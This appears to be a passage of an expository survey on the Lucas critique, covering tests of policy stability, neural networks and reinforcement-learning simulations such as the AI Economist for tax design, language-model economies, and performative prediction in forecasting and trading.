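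The economists Lubik and Surico also describe a "surprising lack of empirical support", but dispute that this makes the critique unimportant. Such tests can easily miss a shift. In the example above, if surprises in inflation become 50 per cent more variable, the slope of the line falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With ten years of quarterly data before the change and ten after, and random swings of about one percentage point in both inflation and output, the estimated change in slope has a standard error of about 0.2. A standard test would detect the change about 8 per cent of the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the economist would need more than 300 years of data under each policy. Jesper Lindé reported in 2001 that these tests tend to miss the shift in samples of realistic length, even in a simulated economy designed so that the critique applies.

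Larger shifts are easier to detect. If expected inflation rose from 2 to 6 per cent, the line would move by 2 per cent of output, which is about four standard errors with the same twenty years of data. The negative results therefore suggest that most past policy changes had modest effects on behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a policy unlike any in the data, which is the kind of policy for which a government most needs a prediction.

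Some relations have clearly broken down. Lucas showed that when money grew one percentage point faster, inflation and interest rates tended to be one point higher. QuantEcon's *Two Illustrations of the Quantity Theory of Money*, a lecture on later work by Sargent and Surico, reports that neither pattern is stable once the sample is extended and divided into periods. But instability alone doesn't show that policy was the cause. Lucas noted that other changes, such as new technology, can also shift θ.

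### Changes too small to notice

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha defended using the older methods to analyse small policy changes. If a central bank departs only slightly from its usual behaviour, people may take a long time to notice the change, and until then they keep behaving as before.

A rough calculation shows how long that might be. Suppose that the central bank's decisions normally differ from what people expect by about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction. The bank now starts to set rates an extra amount d above its usual rule every quarter, without saying so. After n quarters, the average surprise has a standard error of 0.25/√n, so the extra amount stands out by two standard errors when

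n = (2 × 0.25 / d)².

An extra eighth of a point takes 16 quarters to stand out, while an extra half point takes one.

Lucas had already called the hope that behaviour changes slowly "both false and misleading". His first reason was that some policies change behaviour at once. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people's after-tax income falls but they hardly cut their spending, because they expect the income back. The share of income they spend therefore jumps immediately. Leeper and Zha's argument is about small, unannounced changes, so this doesn't count against it, but his second reason does apply. Even if people adjust slowly, their adjustment is a harmful effect of the policy, and economists who look only a few quarters ahead leave it out. The Phillips curves of the time had roughly predicted the start of the inflation of the early 1970s, but not the worse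 trade-off between inflation and unemployment that followed.

Economists still use Leeper and Zha's defence. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) studies how a central bank should choose a path for interest rates when it is unsure how the economy works. In one version, the bank keeps to the chosen path by surprising people every quarter, and the calculation assumes that they never learn to expect this. Kitagawa and Martinalli cite the defence and conclude that the exercise is useful if the surprises are small and the period is short.

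Their own application doesn't fit those conditions well. They took the position of the US central bank at the start of 2006 and calculated the best interest rates for the next eight quarters. The resulting policy was much tighter than the real one and required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that this makes it less believable that people would keep being surprised.

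In another version, the bank announces the whole path at the start, so it surprises people only once. The economist then needs to know how people have responded to news about future interest rates as well as to changes in today's rate. If the data contain enough distinct kinds of news, the economist can combine them to match the expected path under the new policy, and in a large class of models the past responses remain valid. For 2006, Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify three kinds of shock for an eight-quarter path, so they could determine only part of it. When they treated their best estimates as exact, the announced path had a different shape from the surprise path and even the opposite sign. The advice to the central bank depended heavily on what the economist assumed people would know.

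The same reasoning applies to trading. Suppose a stock's volume normally varies by 30 per cent from day to day, and a trader who buys on the eleventh business day of each month adds 10 per cent to that day's volume. A competitor who watches only that day would need 36 months before the extra volume stood out by two standard errors. If the trader added 40 per cent, three months would be enough. A backtest may therefore be a fair guide for a small, secretive trader. It may be a worse guide for commodity index funds, because competitors can respond to their published trading dates as people respond to a tax rule that a government announces.

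### Parameters that only seem structural

Lucas's remedy was to model how people and firms make decisions. Central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which start from people's preferences and firms' technology and calculate how people and firms would behave under a given policy rule. This works only if the parameters describing preferences and technology, which are assumed to be structural, stay the same when policy changes.

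Many of these models use Calvo pricing, a rule that lets a fixed share of firms, chosen at random, change their prices each quarter. If the share is one third, a price lasts about nine months on average. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, other prices rise by about 1.5 per cent in that time, and a firm might well leave its own unchanged. With inflation at 20 per cent, they rise by nearly 15 per cent, and few firms would wait that long. The share of firms that change their prices therefore depends on inflation policy, even though modellers treat it as structural. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics constantly attack Calvo pricing and long-term wage contracts, another standard assumption, for this reason.

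Frisch had thought of this as a matter of degree, with some relations surviving more kinds of change than others. The fixed share may be accurate enough for a move from 2 to 3 per cent inflation but useless for a move to 20. Models that look more structural aren't always more stable. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking households and firms were less stable over time than simpler equations based on past data. Some institutions use both kinds of model. As of 2015, the French Treasury had one DSGE model and one older model that is open to Lucas's objection.

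### Can a neural network learn the response?

A neural network could also learn θ(λ) from data. In their December 2025 blog post *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas tried this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They generated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly and a central bank sets interest rates. They trained the transformer on many versions of this economy with different parameters, then tested it on versions it had not seen.

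The transformer's predictions of output, inflation and interest rates over 50 periods followed the true values closely, missing only some of the extremes. It was less accurate at tracing the effects of a single shock. It usually got the initial direction and rough size right, but its predictions then swung too far and sometimes changed sign. A linear equation fitted to past values, like those Lucas criticised, had an average squared error about ten times as large as the transformer's. Gupta and Imas concluded that AI weakens the critique in practice, at least for "nearby" changes in policy.

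The test was much easier than the one a real economist faces. A reply on another blog, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, makes two objections. First, the transformer received each economy's parameters and shocks, which are enough to solve the model but which no economist can observe. Second, the test parameters came from the same distribution as the training parameters, so the new policies lay within the range covered in training. The reply also reports that the predictions got worse when Apoorva Lal repeated the exercise with parameters further outside that range.

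Gupta and Imas had in effect given the transformer many examples of λ and the behaviour each one produces, and it learned to interpolate between them. This is a valid way to estimate θ(λ), but actual history contains only a few policy rules, and no examples of behaviour under an untried one. In response to criticism, they trained another version on only the economic variables, without parameters or shocks. It predicted better than a Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method. But the filter had to learn from a single history while the transformer had trained on many, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

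Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a stricter test by training networks on data from one policy and testing them on another. The networks had to predict the next quarter from the current state of the economy and the next shock. The table gives a transformer's average error under the new policy, relative to how much each variable normally varies. Under the policy used in training, the networks in the main experiments had errors between about 0.004 and 0.08.

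| Change in policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on a wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.913 | 0.297 |
| Stronger interest-rate response to inflation | 0.194 | 0.140 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.114 | 0.297 |

The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than the amount. But the wider range included the kinds of policy used in the test, as Xu acknowledges. The last column therefore shows what a network can do once it has data on the new policy, not whether it can predict the effects of a policy outside its training data. Xu proposes training on a range of policies and testing on one held back, but has not yet run that test.

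The errors in the first column can come from changes in people's decision rules or from inputs unlike the network's training data. When government spending rises from 20 to 25 per cent of output and stays high for longer, the economy moves outside the range of that data, so the errors would be large even if nobody's decision rules had changed. The interest-rate example is closer to what Lucas had in mind. The central bank doubles its response to inflation and people adjust, but the economy becomes steadier and stays within the range of the training data. The error there was more than twice as large as usual, but far smaller than in the other two rows. Much of the apparent support for the critique probably reflects the ordinary difficulty that neural networks have with unfamiliar inputs.

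*Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, another response to Gupta and Imas, supports their idea that models should learn economic structure instead of assuming it. It argues that in chess and language, general methods with enough computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human expertise. But a chess program can play millions of games under the real rules, while an economist who wants more data on an untried policy has to generate it with a model. Xu warns that if the model is wrong about the new policy, a network trained on its output can also make wrong predictions with high confidence.

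In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Siddhartha Chib and Fei Tan trained a network on about 90 per cent artificial data, generated by a well-known DSGE model, and 10 per cent actual US history. Its forecasts from 2017 onwards were good overall. They captured the tendency of interest rates to stay near zero once they get there, but not when rates would start to rise again. Just before the largest rise in inflation since the 1980s, the network forecast a sharp fall in prices with high confidence.

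## Does it help if the simulated people learn too?

The households and firms in a DSGE model do respond to policy, but economists have to derive their responses mathematically, which limits how varied the people and their choices can be. With reinforcement learning, each simulated person can instead learn its own response to a new tax. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce built with a colleague at Harvard to design income taxes. Its simulated workers change their behaviour when taxes change, but whether real people would react the same way depends on assumptions that the training does not test.

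### Workers who gather, trade and build

Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced the system in *The AI Economist* (2020) and revised it in a second paper with the same main title (2021). The workers live on a grid, where they collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. In the main version, four workers start in different parts of a map divided by water. A game lasts 1,000 steps, split into ten tax years. At each step, a worker can move, build, do nothing, or offer to buy or sell one unit of material for up to 10 coins.

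Each worker learns to maximise its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it owns and L is the labour it has done so far. The parameter η, set at 0.23 in the 2021 version, makes each extra coin worth less than the last. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour, and moving or gathering costs 0.21.

Suppose a worker with 1,000 coins can earn another 20 by building a house. With no tax, those coins add 20 × 1,000^(−0.23), or 4.1 units of utility, about twice the utility lost to the labour of building. The system shares all tax revenue equally, so a worker in a group of four gets back a quarter of the tax it pays. At a tax rate of 70 per cent, the worker keeps 9.5 of the 20 coins. These add only 1.9 units, so building is no longer worth the labour.

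The least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build, though nobody programmed the workers to specialise.

### Training the workers and the government together

Another neural network, the planner, acts as the government. At the start of each tax year, it chooses a rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each of seven income brackets. Its inputs include what the workers own and earn, but not how skilled they are. It is trained mainly to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same.

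Training both at once is unstable, because each change in taxes changes what the workers should do, and each change in their behaviour changes which taxes work best. A planner that tries extreme rates early on can also put the workers off learning to work at all. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in stages:

1. The workers first learn without taxes. Labour costs start low and rise gradually, because a beginner that pays the full cost of every mistake may learn to do nothing.
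2. The planner then starts to set taxes, with a maximum rate that rises from 10 to 100 per cent over 27 million steps.
3. Early in this phase, the planner's choices are close to random. The workers learn to respond to many different taxes before the planner begins to look for a good one.
4. Workers and planner then continue to learn together, with a small reward for varied behaviour so that neither settles too soon.

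The phase with taxes lasts a billion steps, enough for about a million games.

### Results against the Saez formula

The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra unit of income for someone who already earns z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z)).

G(z) is how much the government values an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to the average person. α(z) depends on how many people earn about z and how many earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If people respond strongly to taxes, e is high and the best rate is low.

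The formula is known to be optimal in a simple economy where people choose their working hours once and don't affect one another. In a simulation of such an economy with 100 workers, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula, which suggests that the training method works. In the world of gatherers and builders it did better than the formula:

| Version | Workers | Gain in equality × productivity | Gain in welfare weighted towards the poor |
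|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 16% | – |
| 2021 | 4 | over 12% | over 8% |
| 2021 | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no tax. The planner's smaller gain over the Saez formula in 2021 may partly reflect a fairer comparison. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity from the workers' recent incomes. In 2021, they tried many values and used the one that gave the formula its best result.

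With four workers, the 2021 version of the planner set an odd-looking tax schedule, with the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on either side. The best schedule also changed with the number of workers and with who started near the wood and stone. Zheng and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the planner adapts well, and say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates. But a government would not know which schedule to choose unless it knew which simulated world most resembled its own.

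### How the workers avoided tax

When the tax rate falls at higher incomes, people can pay less tax by earning unevenly from year to year. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50.

High-earning workers learned by themselves to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. They did this under the planner's taxes and the Saez formula, which both had lower rates at some higher incomes, but not under a copy of the US federal schedule, where rates only rise. The planner's results already include this avoidance, because the planner learned to set taxes while the workers were learning to avoid them.

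Simulated workers could therefore be useful for finding loopholes, even if they are poor models of ordinary people. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* suggests using them to look for ways to avoid a proposed tax. But they can find only the loopholes in the simulated rules. In this world, taxable income is the change in a worker's coins over the year, so nobody can hide income or move it abroad.

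### Does learning answer the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because workers adapt along with the taxes. In the previous section's notation, λ is the tax schedule and θ is the workers' behaviour. Training finds θ(λ) for the taxes the planner tries, so the AI Economist avoids the mistake of holding θ fixed.

Lucas's remedy also needed structural parameters. In the AI Economist, these are the workers' goals, skills and available actions. The researchers chose them, and training only determines the behaviour that follows from them.

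The simple economy of 100 workers shows how much this matters. A worker's utility there is its income after tax minus c × l^δ, where l is hours worked, c is a constant and δ is 3.5. A worker with hourly wage ν does best by working until the after-tax pay for another hour just covers its extra cost:

(1 − τ) × ν = c × δ × l^(δ−1).

Hours, and therefore income, are proportional to (1 − τ)^(1/(δ−1)), so their elasticity with respect to 1 − τ is 1/(δ − 1), or 0.4. If the researchers had set δ to 2, the elasticity would have been 1, and the workers would have responded two and a half times as strongly to taxes.

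Comparing the workers' incomes with real ones would not show which value of δ is right, because for either value one can choose wages that produce the same incomes under the current tax. The larger world has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues set skills and labour costs so that incomes roughly matched those in the United States in 2018, but that match is little evidence of how Americans would respond to a different tax.

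Real people also don't get a million games to adapt. Brookings calls the simulated workers "preternaturally rational" and their economy far too simple, since it has no housing market, education, finance or childcare. Most existing tax models instead apply proposed rules to a large sample of real tax returns and take people's responses from earlier research. Brookings says this is fairly accurate for small changes but much less reliable for large ones. Simulated workers that learn are most appealing for large changes, where there is also the least evidence to check them against.

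### Why an elasticity of 0.87 worked best as 3

The 2021 paper also shows how a careful estimate can lead to bad taxes. Zheng and colleagues trained workers under a series of flat taxes, which apply one rate to all income, and fitted the line

log(total income) = e × log(1 − tax rate) + constant.

The slope e was about 0.87, so letting workers keep 10 per cent more of each coin raised total income by about 9 per cent. The researchers then put a range of values for e into the Saez formula, trained workers under each of the resulting taxes, and compared social welfare. Welfare was highest when e was set to about 3. If G is 0.2 and α is 2, for example, raising e from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

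Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trade. When the tax on income between 204 and 510 coins rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less from selling materials, even though they earn too little to pay that rate themselves. The Saez formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that one worker's response doesn't affect another's income. Entering an elasticity of 3 lowers the tax rates, which roughly makes up for the omission. The flat taxes may have contributed too, because workers gain nothing by shifting income between years if every coin is taxed at the same rate.

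The value of 3 is therefore a correction that suits one formula in one simulated world, not a measure of how strongly the workers respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues searched for a new value in each of the other worlds. A government could not find its own value this way, because it would have to try a series of tax systems on its population.

The example supports including trade in a model of taxation, but it doesn't show that the AI Economist includes the right amount. How much a tax on builders hurts gatherers depends on whether the gatherers can sell to someone else, and in this simulation each gatherer has at most three possible customers.

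### The trial with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of the planner's tax schedules on people. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of four played a version of the building game for five minutes under each of four tax systems, in random order: no tax, the US federal rates, the Saez rates and the planner's rates. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

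The game differed from the simulation in several ways:

- Players could not trade, because the researchers found no trading interface that was easy enough to use.
- Only building cost labour, at 15 units per house instead of 10.
- The screen showed how many more houses a player could still build at a profit in the current tax year.
- The planner did not adjust taxes during the game. The researchers used one fixed schedule, which they called "Camelback" for its shape.
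- People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of all tax brackets by three.

The researchers ran 125 games in two batches and analysed 111 of them. They excluded the 14 games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins in total. These low earnings were mainly due to some players having connection problems or not moving.

In the first batch, the planner's tax scored about the same as the Saez formula on equality times productivity. It scored significantly higher than no tax, but not significantly higher than the US federal rates. In the second batch, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a different measure, the sum of the players' utilities with more weight on the poorest.

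The planner's 16 per cent advantage over the Saez formula therefore did not clearly carry over to people. One reason may be that the human game had no trade. In the simulation, the most skilled worker bought more materials from the others under the planner's taxes than under the Saez formula, which raised both equality and output. The human game could not test this effect, which was behind much of the simulated gain.

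The statistics are also weaker than 111 games might suggest. For the first batch, the researchers compared scores person by person, although all four players in a game share the same score. For the second, they compared groups, but the 68 games came from only 17 groups, with four games each. They also excluded games with low output, which could favour a tax that sometimes discourages work. They chose the Camelback schedule from several candidates, partly because schedules from planners with more random behaviour had transferred less well. If they learned this from earlier games with people, the trial was not a completely new test.

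Unlike the trained workers, some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers had learned not to waste time on this, perhaps because they could profit from trading with each other. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trade among the people explains part of the difference, but also that many people intuitively expect to gain by keeping resources to themselves. People often ended with lower utility than the simulated workers, but they improved with practice.

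Even so, the trial gives some reason to think that a tax learned in simulation can work tolerably well with people who behave differently. The 2021 paper does not include a trial with people, and in it Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy.

### Learning from real players instead

Simulated people don't have to be perfectly rational. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained simulated players to imitate real ones, then tested whether this made a difference.

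Their game has four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so players are tempted to contribute nothing and benefit from the others' contributions. One player always receives 10 coins a round. The other three receive the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10.

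The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the division rule that won the most votes from these imitations. Finally, they tested the rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

The new players tried the learned rule and a rival, then voted on which to use in a final paid round:

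| Rival rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule learned from rational players | 57.2% |
| Division by people trained for the task | 63.3% |

The rule in the fourth row is the most relevant to the AI Economist. Koster and colleagues trained it the same way as their own rule, except that the simulated players learned to maximise their own returns instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, the resulting rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the richest. Real players in the rich position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. When all four players started equal, the two rules performed almost identically, so perfectly rational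 players were a good enough model in that case.

The rule learned from imitations also favoured poorer players, by rewarding them for the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Its advantage was smaller against the strongest traditional rule, and it disappeared when the starting amounts were most unequal.

Imitation brings back Lucas's problem, because the networks learned only from people's behaviour under earlier rules. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by testing each new rule on people and retraining the networks on the results. This is practical for a game that takes half an hour and costs up to £8 per player, but a government can't keep testing new rules this way with a national tax system. The players also met each rule for only ten rounds, which may be too few for them to find its weaknesses.

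In a later game, players receive resources and choose whether to give some back to a common pool. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) again trained a planner on imitations of human players and used it to encourage people to contribute enough to sustain the pool.

### Larger economies, few outside tests

Agent-based models had little influence on economic policy even before researchers added reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (Tilbury, 2022) identifies four obstacles. The models need a lot of computing power, their designers have to invent behavioural rules, their results are hard to check and explain, and repeated runs can lead to different advice. Tilbury concludes that reinforcement learning helps only with the behavioural rules and could make some of the other problems worse.

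Researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan have since built more general simulators. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-level method of the AI Economist to other tasks. An outer layer changes the rules of a simulated economy, and the people in the inner layer observe them and learn how to respond. The researchers say only that this "helps mitigate" the Lucas critique.

In their tax experiment, a simulated government learned how high and how progressive to make taxes on income and wealth. Social welfare was higher than with no tax, and households worked less and consumed more. But they compared the learned taxes only with having no tax, and did not test them outside the simulator.

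A separate experiment did use data from people. In a laboratory market, producers forecast the price of a good and produce more when they expect a high price, which pushes the price down. With human participants, prices fluctuate more than they would if everyone forecast perfectly. Evans and colleagues penalized their simulated producers for processing information, then adjusted the penalty to fit the human price data. The average error fell to 0.005, from 0.013 with rational producers. This is an in-sample result, so it doesn't show that the model can predict how people would respond to a new rule. They also didn't use these producers in the tax experiment.

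In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) adapted the ABIDES market simulator to a whole economy, in which households, firms, a central bank and a government can all learn. They took many parameters from earlier research and based wages and working hours on US statistics. They also checked for two familiar patterns: people buying less when prices rise, and interest rates rising with inflation. They recommend the simulator for qualitative analysis, not forecasting, and did not test any policy outside it.

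One experiment had two households, two firms, a central bank and a government that learned how to share out tax credits. The government gave more to the poorer household, which is unsurprising because its reward function put more weight on households with little or no savings.

The same experiment shows that the Lucas critique can still apply when agents learn. The researchers trained all the agents in an economy where productivity changes averaged zero, then tested them with a large, repeated productivity improvement at one firm. That firm lowered its prices and raised wages. But the agents did not learn again under the new conditions, so they were applying rules they had learned in a different economy.

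### Economies of language models

Language models can play simulated people without being trained from scratch in each economy. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model with an invented biography. It is given its income before tax and chooses how much to work. Its utility depends partly on the model's judgement of how satisfied such a person would be. A planner searches for better US tax rates by trying them on these workers. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a similar system, which simulates people with language models instead of fixed behavioural rules and adjusts tax rates in response to what they do.

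*LLM Economist* uses tax brackets from the US federal system. This makes its proposed taxes easier to compare with real ones, but it is not evidence that the simulated workers would respond to them as people do. The language model behind the workers was also trained on a great deal of writing about taxation, so they may behave as economics textbooks say people should.

In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave their language-model households memories and changing moods. They took the households' ages from the 2018 US census and matched their incomes to that year's tax filings. They compared the simulated economy's inflation, unemployment and other indicators with those from models that used fixed rules, trained workers or simpler language-model households. They report that their model's indicators were more stable and realistic. Like the stylized facts used to judge market simulators,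 these comparisons don't test the simulated economy's response to something new, such as an untried tax.

Some of the households' behaviour comes from equations that the researchers wrote. A household's economic mood follows

mood(t) = λ × mood(t−1) + (1 − λ) × new mood,

where the language model supplies the new mood and λ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. (This λ has nothing to do with Lucas's.) At 0.8, an old mood loses half its influence in about three steps. At 0.95, it takes nearly fourteen. When a household's confidence is low, another equation makes it spend less and work more if its mood is bad. People might recover their confidence faster under a government that reliably fights recessions, but λ would stay the same unless the researchers changed it.

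Salesforce extended the AI Economist to pandemics, but its paper *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* says that the results are not meant to inform real policy decisions. An outside assessment that the company commissioned found a risk that officials would use them anyway, because simulation results look precise and objective.

A game like the one in Koster and colleagues' study would be an easy way to start testing language-model workers. Researchers could give them the rule learned from rational players and check whether the richest player stops contributing, as the richest human players did. A fair test would need a new game, since the models' training data may include descriptions of this one.

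## Can a simulation stay valid when its user changes how others behave?

The simulated taxpayers and players in the previous section adapt to each new rule, so a prediction about them has to account for that adaptation. Economists first debated this problem when discussing published forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with authority would change what people did and so make the forecast wrong.

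### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, replied that a forecaster can take the effect of publishing a forecast into account. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, but loses half a point to complacency for every point the forecast is above 50. A forecast of 60 then produces a result of 55, and a forecast of 55 produces 57.5, but a forecast of about 56.7 produces a result that matches it.

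*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives a simple version of the general argument. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast p, where both lie between 0 and 1. The graph of R is a curve in a square, and the outcome equals the forecast on the square's diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that fixed point comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities.

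The theorem doesn't help the pollster find the right number, which depends on how voters respond to polls. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) also notes that Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is unique or stable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may come true by starting a run, and a forecast that it will survive may come true by keeping deposits in place, though failure is a much worse outcome.

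If the response has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, the outcome could be 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a weaker kind of accuracy, calibration, is always achievable, and that calibrated forecasts can be computed efficiently however much they influence events. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibrated forecasts can still have the highest average error of any available forecasts, once we account for their influence on events.

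### The best strategy before and after others adapt

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Their framework also applies to trading strategies.

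Suppose a trader buys a quantity q of some asset each month and earns

q × (10 − cq' − q),

where q' is the quantity that other traders have adapted to. Each unit the trader buys lowers the profit on every unit by 1, through market impact. Each unit that others have learned to expect lowers it by a further c, because they buy first.

Before the trader arrives, q' is zero. A backtest therefore recommends a quantity of 5, which should earn 25, and in the first month it does. But if c is 1, the trader earns nothing once others have adapted, since 5 × (10 − 5 − 5) = 0. The trader can then retrain on the new data, which means choosing the best quantity for the current q':

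q = (10 − cq') / 2.

The table follows this process with c equal to 1:

| Round | Quantity | Earnings before others adapt | Earnings after they adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Eventually | 3.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

At a quantity of 3.33, retraining gives the same answer. This is performative stability, which means a strategy is the best choice given the behaviour it has produced. A trader who foresaw the adaptation would set q' equal to q before looking for the best quantity, and so would maximise q × (10 − 2q). This gives a quantity of 2.5 and earnings of 12.5. Perdomo and colleagues call such a choice performatively optimal.

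Retraining reaches 2.5 in the second round and then moves away from it. While others expect 2.5, the data correctly show that 3.75 would earn more, but the advantage disappears when they adapt again. A trader who moves from 3.33 back to 2.5 loses 0.7 at first, then gains 2.1 as others adapt to the smaller quantity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second effect steering, as opposed to learning, and compare stable points to echo chambers. The data at a stable point never contradict the strategy, because they don't show how others would behave if the trader did something else.

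When a forecast influences the outcome, a wrong forecast can score better than a correct one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin becomes more likely to land on the side that the forecast favours. A forecast of 75 per cent might be exactly right, while a forecast of 83 per cent raises the true chance to only 77 per cent. The second forecast still has a smaller average squared error, because it makes the coin more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never exactly matches the resulting probability.

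### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if others respond weakly enough. In the form given by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the condition is

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far other people's behaviour shifts when the strategy changes by one unit, and β measures how much that shift changes the benefit of adjusting the strategy. γ measures how sharply results worsen as the strategy moves away from the best choice. In the trading example, ε is 1, β is c and γ is 2, so retraining converges if c is below 2. Each round of retraining multiplies the strategy's distance from the stable point by c/2, so the distance halves each round when c is 1.

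With c equal to 3 and no negative quantities, retraining alternates between 5 and 0 forever. The trader buys 5 and earns 25 until others adapt, then loses 50 a month until the next retraining cuts the quantity to 0. Others then stop expecting the purchases, so the following retraining returns to 5. There is a stable quantity of 2, consistent with the fixed-point argument, but full retraining never reaches it. A more cautious trader who moved only a third of the way to each new answer would go from 5 to 3.33 to 2.22 and settle at 2, which earns 4. The best choice is even lower, at 1.25, which earns 6.25.

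The trader's own market impact helps retraining converge, because it makes very large purchases unattractive. Without it, the best response to any market would be either the largest allowed position or none, and retraining could keep switching between the two. Perdomo and colleagues show that in problems of this kind, retraining can fail to converge however weakly others respond.

When the response is weak and the objective is sharply curved, the stable and optimal strategies are close together. At c = 0.1, the stable quantity earns only 0.2 per cent less than the best one, against 11 per cent less at c = 1. A small trader may therefore lose little by retraining and ignoring its effect on others' behaviour. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which searching directly for the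 optimum is practical.

### Strategies with many steps

Real trading strategies make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to this case by letting both the rewards and the way one situation leads to another depend on the strategy in use.

A stable strategy can still earn less than another strategy. In a simple example, a program repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, choosing a with probability x. Action a gives a reward of ½ − kx and action b gives ½ + kx, where k is a small positive number. Since b's reward is never lower, always choosing b is stable, and it earns ½ each time. But choosing a with probability ¼ raises b's reward enough to bring the average to ½ + k/8.

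Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. With ten possible situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards that shift by 0.01 per unit of change in the strategy, their formula requires a penalty weight of about 76,000. Each reward is around 1, so the penalty would far outweigh the rewards. The formula covers the worst case, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

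*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models other participants as adapting slowly, so today's environment depends partly on yesterday's. Its method trains on data from several past strategies together instead of only the latest, which suits environments where past conditions have lasting effects.

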